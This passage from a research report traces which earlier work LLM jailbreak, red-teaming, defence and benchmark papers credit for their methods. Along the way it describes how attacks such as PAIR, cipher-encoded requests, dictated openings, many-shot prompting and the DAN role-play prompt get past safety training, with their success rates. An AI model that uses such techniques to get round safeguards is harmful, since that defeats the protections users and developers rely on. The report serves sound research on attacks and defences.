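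Ganguli and colleagues also describe their work as "heavily inspired by" adversarial testing in natural language processing, and cite a dozen papers for it. These citations are coded as framing because the paper credits them with inspiration, not with a particular procedure. If they were coded as method, text work would make up a large majority of the paper's method citations, and the count for image work would stay the same. The paper cites only two references on image work, and five times as many on content moderation, crowd work and psychological well-being, which the team read to protect its workers.

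Only two works appear in the reference lists of all four papers, and neither is an image paper. One is *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), in which Emily Dinan and colleagues had people write messages that would get past a classifier of offensive language, then retrained the classifier on those messages. Dinan and one of her co-authors, Jason Weston, later helped create BAD. The other work is a 2021 paper by Bartolo and colleagues on generating adversarial questions for question-answering systems.

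The BAD study counts as text research here because the researchers published it in natural language processing, and the alignment category covers only laboratory safety teams and alignment organisations. Perez and colleagues call the study "manual red teaming", so classifying by activity instead of community would move it, along with Dinan's study, to red-teaming. Either way, researchers in dialogue safety were paying people to break chatbots before the alignment laboratories published on the practice.

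### One paper that credits both fields

In the table, only Ziegler and colleagues cite an image method. They wanted to know whether training could make a model almost never fail, even when someone is trying to make it fail. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model added one sentence to a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character.

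The researchers first had contractors write continuations that described injuries but that the classifier would accept, then used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful ones. In a third round, contractors had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. Compared with the original classifier, the time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The training did not reduce performance on ordinary stories, but some failures remained.

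Ziegler and colleagues credit adversarial training to three sources in a single citation: Goodfellow's 2014 paper on image classifiers and web posts by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Goodfellow's paper is the obvious origin by date, since it came out about four years before Christiano's post, but Christiano was probably the more direct influence because he proposed the Redwood project behind Ziegler's paper.

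The two routes are connected, because Christiano co-wrote *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* in 2018 with Goodfellow, Nicholas Carlini and others. Ziegler and colleagues cite that paper when they explain that their attackers may change the text as much as they like, whereas most image research limits the size of a change. If the lack of a limit counts as part of a borrowed objective, image work has two method citations here instead of one. But like Zou's citations for universality and transfer, this one appears only in a survey of related work, so the stricter choice is to code it as framing too.

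Ziegler and colleagues call Dinan's study the most similar to theirs on the human side of the work. They credit the idea of highlighting influential words to Wallace and colleagues, who had built an interface for writing trick questions. Ziegler's paper draws on image research more clearly than the others do, but its attack came largely from text research. Goodfellow contributed the idea of what to do with the results.

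### Robustness researchers who cite image work in an appendix

PAIR is a useful test of whether researchers take methods from a field they know, because its authors knew the image literature well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* collects Alexander Robey's research, including PAIR, as work on robustness, and his co-author Eric Wong had published on provable defences against adversarial examples in 2018. If familiarity were enough, PAIR should cite several image methods.

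Chao and colleagues cite 12 image papers, or 22% of their references, but none of these is a method citation. Among the papers tallied so far on suffixes and red-teaming, only Zou's has a higher share, at 29%, and it has no image method citations either. All 12 of the image papers Chao and colleagues cite appear in an appendix on related work. The appendix cites them when introducing adversarial examples, adversarial training, certified defences, and attacks that can only send queries to an image classifier. These query-only attacks are the nearest precedent for PAIR, which also works only by sending queries, and Chao and colleagues count how many it needs. But the appendix describes the earlier attacks as designed for a separate setting.

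In PAIR, an attacking model receives a harmful objective and writes a prompt. The target replies, and a third model judges whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker sees the prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations at once with at most three attempts in each, so each objective took at most 90 queries. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of objectives with an average of 10 queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with about 256,000. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of objectives against Llama-2 and on none against Claude 2.

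Most successes came on the first or second attempt, which fits the later finding by Kramár's team that repeated turns with feedback did worse than the same number of fresh starts.

Chao and colleagues make two citations for their method, one for chain-of-thought reasoning, which the attacker uses in its assessments, and one for persuasion strategies from the 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues. They first posted their paper in October 2023, so they must have added the Zeng citation in a revision. Someone coding citations from the first preprint would have found at most one of the two. Chao and colleagues say in the abstract that PAIR was inspired by social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access, but they don't cite a source for that.

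Chao and colleagues say that PAIR is similar to the iterative version of Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a method from outside research on attacks. APE, published by Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model to write and select better prompts for ordinary tasks. Chao and colleagues note the resemblance without saying that PAIR drew on APE, so the citation is coded as framing. If it were a method citation, the credit would go to automated prompt search, which belongs to text work.

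The reference list omits at least one public source. As a baseline, the team tested ten popular jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared them. The paper names the site in its text but not in its references, so the tally includes no public jailbreak sources for this paper.

### Later papers cite Perez without crediting the method

None of the five later papers considered here cites Perez's paper as a source of methods. This suggests that alignment-community red-teaming was not the main source of later methods, since Perez's paper was early, prominent and about exactly this task. Two of the five appeared after PAIR, namely *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

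| Paper | Role of the citation to Perez | Main source credited for finding failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Recent work on automation, for a future comparison | Earlier studies with crowdworkers |
| Ziegler and colleagues | A possible improvement for future work | Adversarial training and Dinan's study |
| Chao and colleagues | An earlier method that needs prompt engineering | Zeng's persuasion strategies |
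| Samvelyan and colleagues | The prevailing approach, for contrast | MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search |
| Wei, Chen and colleagues | Background on automated testing | None named |

Ziegler's team tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker. They cite Perez to recommend better ways for others to do this with reinforcement learning, but don't report using those methods themselves.

Samvelyan and colleagues come closest to giving credit. They call Perez's method the "prevailing approach to automatic red teaming" and say that, like theirs, it uses language models to write attacks. But they object that it trades variety for success, and Perez's own results support this. Their alternative uses a grid of 100 cells, each combining one of ten kinds of harm with one of ten styles of attack. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit another, so a role-play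 prompt about planning a crime might become a misspelled prompt about fraud. The model under attack answers the new prompt, and a judging model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the second cell. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer stays in that cell.

Each cell keeps its own best prompt, so one successful trick can't take over the whole collection as "invisible" did. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts worked against two Llama models. The procedure comes from MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015 as a way to evolve many different good solutions instead of a single best one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on Rainbow Teaming, also presents it as quality-diversity search, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites. None of the five hypotheses covers this source, which comes from outside image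 research, text research, alignment research and the public.

The lack of method citations probably understates Perez's influence. PAIR and Rainbow Teaming both keep Perez's arrangement, in which one model writes the attack, the target answers and another model judges the answer. Both teams had read Perez's paper, and Samvelyan's team presents its method as an improvement on Perez's. If that counted as a method citation, alignment-community red-teaming would have at least one. But APE shows that researchers were building similar loops for ordinary prompts, so once language models could write good prompts, people might have thought of using them for attacks without Perez.

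The paper by Wei, Chen and colleagues is an example of what red-teaming papers cited by the end of 2025. They treat red-teaming as a search for varied prompts that score highly for vulnerability and cover six kinds of threat. On one open OpenAI model, their search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, while human experts with the same budget found 12. They begin their related-work section with Szegedy, Goodfellow, Carlini and Wagner, Mądry, and Papernot, whose work they call an important foundation. They then explain that red-teaming differs from this work because the attacks are in natural language and whether a reply is harmful depends on context. They also compare automated red-teaming to fuzzing, a technique from 1990 in which software testers feed a program many unexpected inputs. They cite no earlier work when describing their own evolutionary search.

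## Which earlier work do studies of hand-written jailbreaks cite?

People wrote the first ChatGPT jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Researchers who study these jailbreaks cite posts and news reports more often than research on image-model robustness. Four such studies have 266 references in total, including 27 to public jailbreak sources, seven to image-domain robustness work and three to red-teaming by the alignment community.

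*Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, proposes two explanations of why jailbreaks work and tests 30 attack methods. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes jailbreaks collected from Reddit, websites and Discord. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with people who attack language models. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) shows that ciphers and paraphrases can get past safety training.

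The counts come from the preprint of Wei's paper, the version of Shen's with data up to December 2023, the December 2024 version of Inie's and the revised version of Goldstein's. Inie's and Goldstein's papers are not in the sample of twenty. The counts exclude three papers on hand-written jailbreaks that are in the sample: one by Liu and Deng, one by Zeng and one by Anil.

| Paper | References | Image robustness | Text adversarial | Alignment training | Alignment red-teaming | Public sources | Method citations (image / text / public / other) |
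|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 58 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 16 | 0 / 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Shen and colleagues | 96 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 / 1 / 0 / 2 |
| Inie and colleagues | 73 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 39 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

The last column covers only credits for ways of attacking models or writing test questions. It leaves out interview methods, statistics and evaluation tools.

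Many of the other codes are debatable. Papers on tampering with a model's training or extracting its training data count as "other", though some readers would call them text work. Counting a book and a government taxonomy on attacking machine learning in general as image papers would raise Inie's image count to three. Counting a paper on detecting tampered networks would raise Shen's to one, and counting a 2012 paper by Biggio on corrupting training data would raise Goldstein's to six. Goldstein's list would have one red-teaming paper if Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* counted as red-teaming rather than as a defence, and Inie's would have two if a paper on red-teaming as a game counted. Two of Shen's six public sources are also debatable, because they are websites for sharing prompts of all kinds. Public sources would still outnumber image papers after all of these changes, but the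 lead depends heavily on Wei's list, which has 16 of the 27 public sources.

### How Wei's team set jailbreaks apart

Wei and colleagues cite two surveys, one of adversarial attacks in general and one of attacks on text, but no individual paper on adversarial images. They then explain how jailbreaks differ from these attacks. A jailbreak elicits an ability instead of causing an error, it can often be written without regard to the particular request, and people can usually read it.

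The last two differences are weaker than the first. Universal perturbations that worked on almost any image had been known since 2016, and Wallace's triggers, which Wei and colleagues cite, worked on many different texts. Wei and colleagues do limit the contrast to "much of this literature". The jailbreaks people were sharing in early July 2023 were generally readable, but later that month Zou's team published suffixes that look like nonsense. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how Wei's team saw its own work, but not of a lasting boundary between the fields.

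"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" cites the red-teaming studies by Perez and Ganguli. Its main test set combines 16 harmful requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 with 16 adapted from Ganguli's red-teaming transcripts. The second 16 were chosen to cover all 17 of Ganguli's labels for kinds of harm. Developers had used such examples in safety training, so a jailbreak that worked on these requests succeeded where the training should have been strongest. Under the coding rules, the Ganguli citation is a material citation because the red-teamers supplied requests to test, not a way of getting them answered.

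Wei and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Kang and colleagues for their method of splitting up sensitive words, and the GPT-4 report for an attack through the developer's standing instructions. They credit a post on the web forum LessWrong for an attack in which the model itself disguises the request. They also followed a paper by Shaikh and colleagues in having GPT-4 write 317 more test questions. A Reddit post on word-splitting could count as another method citation, but they credit their version to Kang.

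The LessWrong post is hard to categorize. It counts as a public source because it is a pseudonymous forum post, but LessWrong is also a main meeting place of the alignment community. Three of Wei's 16 public references are to posts there. If the one that supplied a method counted as alignment work, the paper's method citations would include one from alignment researchers and none from the public.

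### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues call their first hypothesis competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Their example is the objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. In simplified form, the training maximises

reward − *β*·(drift from the earlier model) + *γ*·(fit to ordinary text)

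The reward term accounts for safety, while the other two terms keep the model close to what it learned before. Suppose the earlier model would refuse half the time at some point in a reply. If the model is trained to always refuse there, its KL divergence from the earlier model, the same measure used in Perez's penalty, is log 2, or about 0.7. If the reply has already begun by agreeing, the earlier model might refuse only once in a thousand times, and the divergence is then log 1000, or about 6.9, which is ten times as large.

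One of the tests used an attack that tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, an idea that Zou's team later built into its objective. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of the 32 requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. The exact rates mean little with so few requests, but a similar test, which banned the usual phrases of refusal, produced harmful answers to 25% of requests, and to none when its rules were reversed.

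This hypothesis draws on alignment training work, the largest academic category in Wei's list apart from "other". All ten citations in that category are framing citations, since they describe the training under attack. The hypothesis also draws on jailbreaks written by the public. Wei and colleagues use it to explain DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a widely shared prompt that asks the model to play a character without rules. People were already using DAN before the hypothesis was proposed.

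The second hypothesis is mismatched generalisation. Models learn from a far wider range of text in pretraining than in safety training, so they may understand a request in a form they have never learned to refuse. If so, a more capable model can be easier to attack. Wei and colleagues tested the hypothesis with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of encoded requests, while GPT-3.5 did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

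The underlying idea that a model may behave badly on inputs unlike its training examples is common across machine learning. Image robustness researchers study it too, but Wei and colleagues cite none of them for it. Their examples of disguised requests come from Kang's paper, Reddit, Twitter and LessWrong. They admit that their evidence for both hypotheses is indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the details of their training.

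The hypotheses did help Wei's team design attacks. The team also tested four popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the website that Chao's team used. Members of the public had found these jailbreaks without a theory, and the best one got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 75% of requests, compared with 94% for the best attack by Wei's team. On Anthropic's Claude, the same prompt failed every time, while the best attack by Wei's team succeeded on 84% of requests. Anthropic had probably trained Claude against role-play, which the public prompts relied on.

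### Where attackers learned their techniques

Reference lists show what researchers read, but the people who wrote the jailbreaks may have read none of that work. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, starting with those most active in online discussions. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), an artist and a person who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

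The people Inie and colleagues interviewed had mostly learned from each other. They named Twitter, Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok as places to pick up ideas. One described a group of perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who kept reworking the same idea, as in improvised comedy. The researchers used the interviews to list 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Many of these are based on persuasion, fiction or role-play, which take skill with language but no knowledge of machine learning.

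One interviewee, a professional red-teamer, said their team had first attacked language models with an algorithmic framework from academic research. For the next systems, the team started over and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing in the last six months", because the output was now text rather than a number. Another interviewee compared knowing a system's hidden instructions to the "white box" setting in adversarial research, where the attacker can see inside the model. This suggests that at least some interviewees knew that literature, although this example borrows an analogy from it rather than a technique.

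This is good evidence that the public was a source, though it comes from a small and connected group. Inie and colleagues found some of their interviewees by asking others whom to talk to, which would tend to exaggerate how much attackers learn from one another. It is also hard to separate the public from researchers here, since the interviewees' employers included Google, Microsoft and several universities.

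Shen and colleagues provide a much larger sample with less detail about each person. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 79% of these accounts shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one Discord account shared 36 over 250 days.

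The team counted how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another and sorted similar prompts into 131 groups. Most groups were small and short-lived, but prompts in the 11 largest spread across seven sources on average and stayed in circulation for 208 days. They usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites about 23 days later. So jailbreaks passed from person to person with small changes, much as the interviewees described. This method probably misses a lot of borrowing, because it can't detect when someone takes an idea and rewrites it from scratch.

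In *Don't Listen To Me*, a 2024 study of 92 people by Yu, Liu and colleagues, participants without training in computing also managed to jailbreak models. One of their three main approaches was to imitate existing prompts. Participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking highly tended to do better, which suggests that exposure to other people's jailbreaks helped more than technical education.

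Shen and colleagues drew on text research for their own attack. By November 2023, OpenAI had blocked most of the jailbreaks they had collected, so they tested whether small changes would make the prompts work again. They introduced typing errors with CheckList, a 2020 tool for testing language software, which they call a "representative adversarial attack". Changing 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. This report counts CheckList as "other" because it is a test suite, but it could reasonably count as text adversarial work, in which case two of Shen's three method citations would be in that category.

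### What the reference lists leave out

Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks and cite six references for them, five of which are to websites, a subreddit and a Discord server where people share prompts. The list is this short partly for ethical reasons. Shen and colleagues promised not to identify any user and to report only totals, so they couldn't credit individual authors. Inie and colleagues likewise avoid naming their interviewees when quoting them, and use numbers instead. They thank 26 people by name in the acknowledgements, but most of them aren't in the reference list.

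Prompts in one of Shen's large groups took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit because people on the Discord server had asked others not to spread them where developers might notice.

The original source of a jailbreak is hard to find even when it is public. Wei and colleagues cite a 2022 Reddit post for DAN, but the earliest version in Shen's collection dates from 8 January 2023 and comes from a different part of Reddit. Shen's team set out to trace how jailbreaks spread and had access to far more posts than most researchers read, yet they apparently missed the post that Wei's team cites.

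Encoded requests show how citations can leave out a technique's earlier public use. One of Inie's interviewees described using Base64 and ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, in the winter of 2022–23. Wei and colleagues published tests of both in July 2023. They cite nobody for either, though they say that versions of several of their attacks were already circulating in public. Goldstein and colleagues made ciphers their main attack in 2025. They acknowledge that the idea isn't new, but they cite only academic papers as precedents, so someone who read only that list would conclude that academics had invented the technique.

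They may have been right not to credit anyone, since Base64 and ROT13 are familiar to most programmers and several people could have thought of using them independently. Goldstein and colleagues don't cite Wei's paper either, although their central claim, that better models are easier to attack in this way, is very close to mismatched generalisation. They say they began in May 2023, before Wei's paper appeared, and failed because the models of the time couldn't handle the encoded messages. Wei's team had the same trouble with ROT13 on GPT-4 and guessed that a later model might be able to decode it. By late 2024, simple ciphers worked on most of the leading models that Goldstein's team tried. In a test with 50 harmful requests on three sizes of Meta's Llama model, the largest was the least safe.

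Users and researchers had also tried giving models examples on a smaller scale before *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). In the winter of 2022–23, one of Inie's interviewees was already recommending examples as a way to make a model continue in the same way. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested an attack with a few harmful examples, which succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* fills a prompt with hundreds of demonstrations of bad behaviour, which became possible when developers let models read much longer prompts. Its authors include Deep Ganguli and Ethan Perez, so researchers from the red-teaming papers did help to develop a jailbreak.

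These cases suggest that reference lists understate the public's contribution, probably by a lot. It is impossible to say exactly how much, because a jailbreak's early appearance on a forum doesn't prove that a later researcher saw it there.

### Computer security as a further source

Computer security supplied at least one jailbreak technique, though none of the five hypotheses covers it separately. Kang and colleagues set out to apply standard security attacks to language models, including disguising malicious instructions and splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. Wei and colleagues call this paper one of the two closest to theirs and adapt the splitting attack from it. The citation counts as text work because the target is a language model. The only text method citation in Wei's list is therefore to a paper that draws on security research rather than on attacks on text classifiers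 such as HotFlip.

Inie and colleagues also draw an analogy from computer security, tracing prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. In both cases, a system fails to separate its developer's instructions from a user's input. One of their references for prompt injection is a comic strip about SQL injection. But prompt injection is only one of their 12 strategies, and much of the rest draws more on persuasion than on hacking.

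Shen's paper is weaker evidence than it first appears. Most of the researchers work at a security research centre, and 12 of their 96 references come from four computer-security conferences. They also describe jailbreaks in security terms, such as "privilege escalation" for a prompt that claims special access. But they chose these labels after reading the prompts, and the people who wrote the prompts may never have heard the terms. None of the attacks come from the 12 conference papers. Shen and colleagues cite one of those papers, on detecting fraudulent shopping sites, as an example of how well language models perform.

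### An image method used on images

Goldstein and colleagues give the clearest account of jailbreaks as descendants of image attacks. They trace the research from Biggio through Szegedy and Goodfellow to attacks on text and universal triggers, and say that researchers then "transferred their body of knowledge" to large language models. La Malfa had published two of the papers on text robustness that they cite, so he had seen part of this history himself. Their history of the research community is plausible, but the ciphers in their main attack don't come from any of these papers.

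Goldstein's team borrowed an image method for a smaller experiment. They asked an image generator for a prohibited picture that included visual elements meant to mislead the classifier checking the result. They describe these as classic techniques against image classifiers and cite a survey of attacks in computer vision, which is the only citation for an image method in the four papers. Carlini's team had also used an image attack on models that accepted pictures. Both teams were working with pixels, and the old methods needed little adaptation. Goldstein's team gives examples of success but no success rate, so it is hard to know how well the method worked.

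Only one reference in Inie's list is about images, and it is much less accurate. Inie and colleagues credit Goodfellow with showing that tiny changes can make a classifier label any picture an ostrich, but the 2018 paper they cite is about images that fool both computers and people. The famous ostrich pictures are in Szegedy's 2013 paper. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, which depends only on such attacks being older than chatbots.

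## Did defences and benchmarks draw on image robustness research?

Researchers who defend language models or measure their safety credit image research for their methods more often than attackers do. In three prominent papers on defences and benchmarks, six of the nine method citations are to work on image robustness, compared with one of 22 in the red-teaming papers.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts a defence for image classifiers to chatbots. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 attack methods on 33 models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a public leaderboard of attacks and defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained filters for its Claude models and paid people to attack the filters. The table covers the first three papers. For the fourth, the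 evidence is the work it credits when describing its design and tests.

| Paper | References | Image robustness | Text adversarial | Alignment training | Alignment red-teaming | Public sources | Method citations (image / text / alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | 89 | 29 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 97 | 17 | 39 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
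| Chao and colleagues | 64 | 2 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 / 0 / 0 |

The counts come from the June 2024 revision of SmoothLLM, the preprint of HarmBench (which lists one paper twice, counted once here) and a mid-2024 revision of JailbreakBench. The last column covers credits for how a defence or benchmark works and for how researchers tested a defence. It excludes datasets, judges, routine settings and attacks run as baselines. For HarmBench, it covers only the main text.

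Several codes are debatable. Robey's list includes ten papers on data augmentation and natural changes in data, which count as "other" but could raise the image total to 39. Four papers in Mazeika's list on attacking chatbots through pictures count as text work, as Carlini's paper did. The 2023 red-teaming paper by Casper and colleagues counts as alignment red-teaming, though its authors are academics. Recoding these papers would not affect the method citations. Three of SmoothLLM's four image method citations are to papers on one technique, and counting them as a single source would reduce the image share from six of nine to four of seven.

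### A vote among noisy copies

Robey and colleagues sort defences for image classifiers into two classes. Empirical defences make known attacks fail more often, while certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The most common certified defence is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. Instead of labelling an image *x* once, the classifier *f* labels many copies with random noise added, and the most common label wins:

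*g*(*x*) = the label *c* for which the probability that *f*(*x* + noise) = *c* is highest

The votes also show how far an attacker would have to move the image. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is flat. If 84% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", the boundary must be about one σ away, because 84% of a bell curve lies below one standard deviation above its mean. An attacker therefore has to move the image at least that far before "cat" loses its majority. A flat boundary is the worst case, so the same minimum distance holds for a boundary of any shape. In practice, the vote share is an estimate, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

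Robey and colleagues noticed that the suffixes found by GCG, the search by Zou's team, often stop working if a few of their characters change. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the user's prompt and randomly change *q*% of the characters in each.
2. Get the language model's reply to each copy.
3. Have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies on the winning side.

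The vote matters because a single altered copy may still work as a jailbreak. Suppose each copy has an 80% chance of drawing a safe reply. With five copies, at least three must be safe for the defence to succeed, which happens with probability

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

With eleven copies, the chance of a safe majority is about 99%. However, voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so if each copy has only a 40% chance of being safe, a vote among five lowers the chance of a safe result to 32%.

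### What is left of the guarantee

Unlike the proof for images, the proof for text assumes that the suffix is *k*-unstable, which Robey and colleagues define as meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. Given *k*, they can calculate the chance that one altered copy is safe, and then the chance that the vote is safe.

Their prompts for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, of which about 96 were the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters means changing 16, and about nine of those will fall in the suffix. If the attack survives seven changes but not eight, each copy is safe about 80% of the time, as in the example above. (The formula that Robey and colleagues print for this step undercounts the ways the changes can fall in the suffix. In a three-character prompt with a two-character suffix, one random change hits the suffix two times in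 three, but the formula gives one in three. The 80% here uses the correct count.)

The image guarantee covers every change within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented, while the text guarantee covers only a suffix whose *k* is already known. An attacker could look for a suffix that survives more changes, or use a jailbreak that doesn't depend on exact characters. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. It describes GCG fairly well, but it makes the result closer to a model of one attack than to a certificate of safety.

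Their experiments fit this reading. On a shared set of requests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 82% to 47%. PAIR writes readable prompts, and a few typing errors don't destroy their meaning. A simple filter that rejects improbable text did about as well as SmoothLLM against GCG. Averaged over four models, GCG succeeded 0.5% of the time against the filter and 0.75% against SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, which succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 36% against the filter.

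SmoothLLM also needs far fewer queries than the image defence it adapts, typically 20 or fewer per prompt rather than hundreds or thousands per image. Even two copies of the prompt cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 14%. However, the defence reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary questions. On a test of physical common sense, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 77% to 70% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed.

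Robey and colleagues write that randomised smoothing motivated SmoothLLM, that they used the technique's design principles, and that their definition "was indeed influenced by" the one for images. They also list the differences: a classifier predicts one label while a chatbot writes text of any length, the attacks have different aims, and character changes are discrete while Gaussian noise is continuous. The closest precedent they name is a 2023 paper that smoothed vision and language models by dropping random tokens. Wong co-wrote both papers, so part of the move from images to text had already happened within the group.

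SmoothLLM is the clearest case of direct borrowing from image research among the papers tallied. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), whose eight authors include all four of SmoothLLM's, also describes its method as based on randomised smoothing, but it replaces SmoothLLM's random character changes with changes that keep the prompt's meaning.

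### Adversarial training gets cheaper

Mazeika and colleagues borrow from image research but say their problem is different. In an appendix, they note that automated red-teaming, unlike adversarial perturbation, puts no limit on what a red-teamer may write. They also say that adversarial training against perturbations makes a model's answers change more smoothly as the input changes, while training against red-teaming restricts what the model may output.

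Mazeika and colleagues still wanted to train a model on attacks, but generating attacks during training is slow, a problem image researchers had already faced. GCG took 20 minutes to produce a single test case on a high-end chip. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had avoided this problem by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues instead drew on research into fast adversarial training for images, citing a 2019 paper by Shafahi and colleagues, and kept a pool of 180 attacks that they improved gradually. At each of 500 training steps, they took eight attacks from the pool, ran GCG on them for five steps, and trained the model to resist the updated attacks. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

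Building those 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 hours on one chip. The whole training run took 16 hours on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours.

The training lowers two losses for each attack. One falls as the model becomes more likely to give a fixed refusal. The other is −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the harmful reply that the attack aims for. Perez's team had used the same expression as a reward for finding offensive replies. Mazeika and colleagues don't credit Perez for the formula, which is standard enough not to need a citation.

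GCG succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with about 31% for two Llama-2 models, the next most robust. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, so training on one kind of attack doesn't protect fully against others.

HarmBench also contains the only method citation to an earlier red-teaming paper in any of the tallies. Mazeika and colleagues say they follow Perez and Zou in defining the task as designing test cases that draw a given behaviour from a model. This counts as a method citation because they adopt the definition and build their measure of success on it, although the definition is so general that one could call the citation a courtesy.

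### Leaderboards and attacks made to measure

JailbreakBench has the lowest share of image references of the three papers, at 3%, but one of its two image references is to RobustBench, a 2021 leaderboard for image classifiers. Chao and colleagues based their own leaderboard on its code. Five of the twelve JailbreakBench researchers had helped build RobustBench.

The other reference is to a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. If an attack fails against a defence it wasn't designed for, that is only weak evidence that the defence works. Chao and colleagues therefore standardised how to run the defences in the benchmark but not the attacks, because each defence may call for a different one. They also warn that prompts found on an undefended model can give only a lower bound on how often a defence fails.

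JailbreakBench's first tests were not adaptive, however. It reused prompts found on undefended models and called this possibly the simplest type of evaluation, so its citation for adaptive attacks is coded as framing. If designing a benchmark to accept adaptive attacks counted as using the method, both of its method citations would be to image work.

Even in JailbreakBench's simple tests, SmoothLLM performed worse than first reported. Robey and colleagues had found that it reduced the success rate of an attack based on random search to nearly zero. In JailbreakBench, the same type of attack still succeeded on 68% of requests to Vicuna and 56% to GPT-4. The requests and judges differed, and Robey's headline figures used the settings of *N* and *q* that worked best, while JailbreakBench fixed them in advance. Robey co-wrote both papers, so the difference is more likely to come from the test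 than from a rival's bias.

Robey's team tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack, citing Tramèr. GCG needs a gradient, but SmoothLLM takes a vote among randomly altered prompts, which has no gradient. So they built a stand-in that alters tokens instead of characters, attacked it with a modified GCG, and tried the resulting suffixes on the real defence. These were no stronger than ordinary suffixes. That is encouraging, but the result is only as reliable as the stand-in, and Carlini's tests had shown that a weak text attack can easily make a fragile model look safe.

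Both benchmarks needed a way to decide whether an attack had succeeded, which image research couldn't supply. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model given a suitable prompt, agreed with the experts 91% of the time. The method Zou's team had used, which looks for stock refusal phrases, agreed only 56% of the time.

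### Filters tested by bounty hunters

Sharma and colleagues left the chatbot unchanged and added two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the chatbot's reply after every token and can cut it off partway. To train the classifiers, the team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They translated and paraphrased the examples, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and added harmless conversations so that the classifiers wouldn't block too much.

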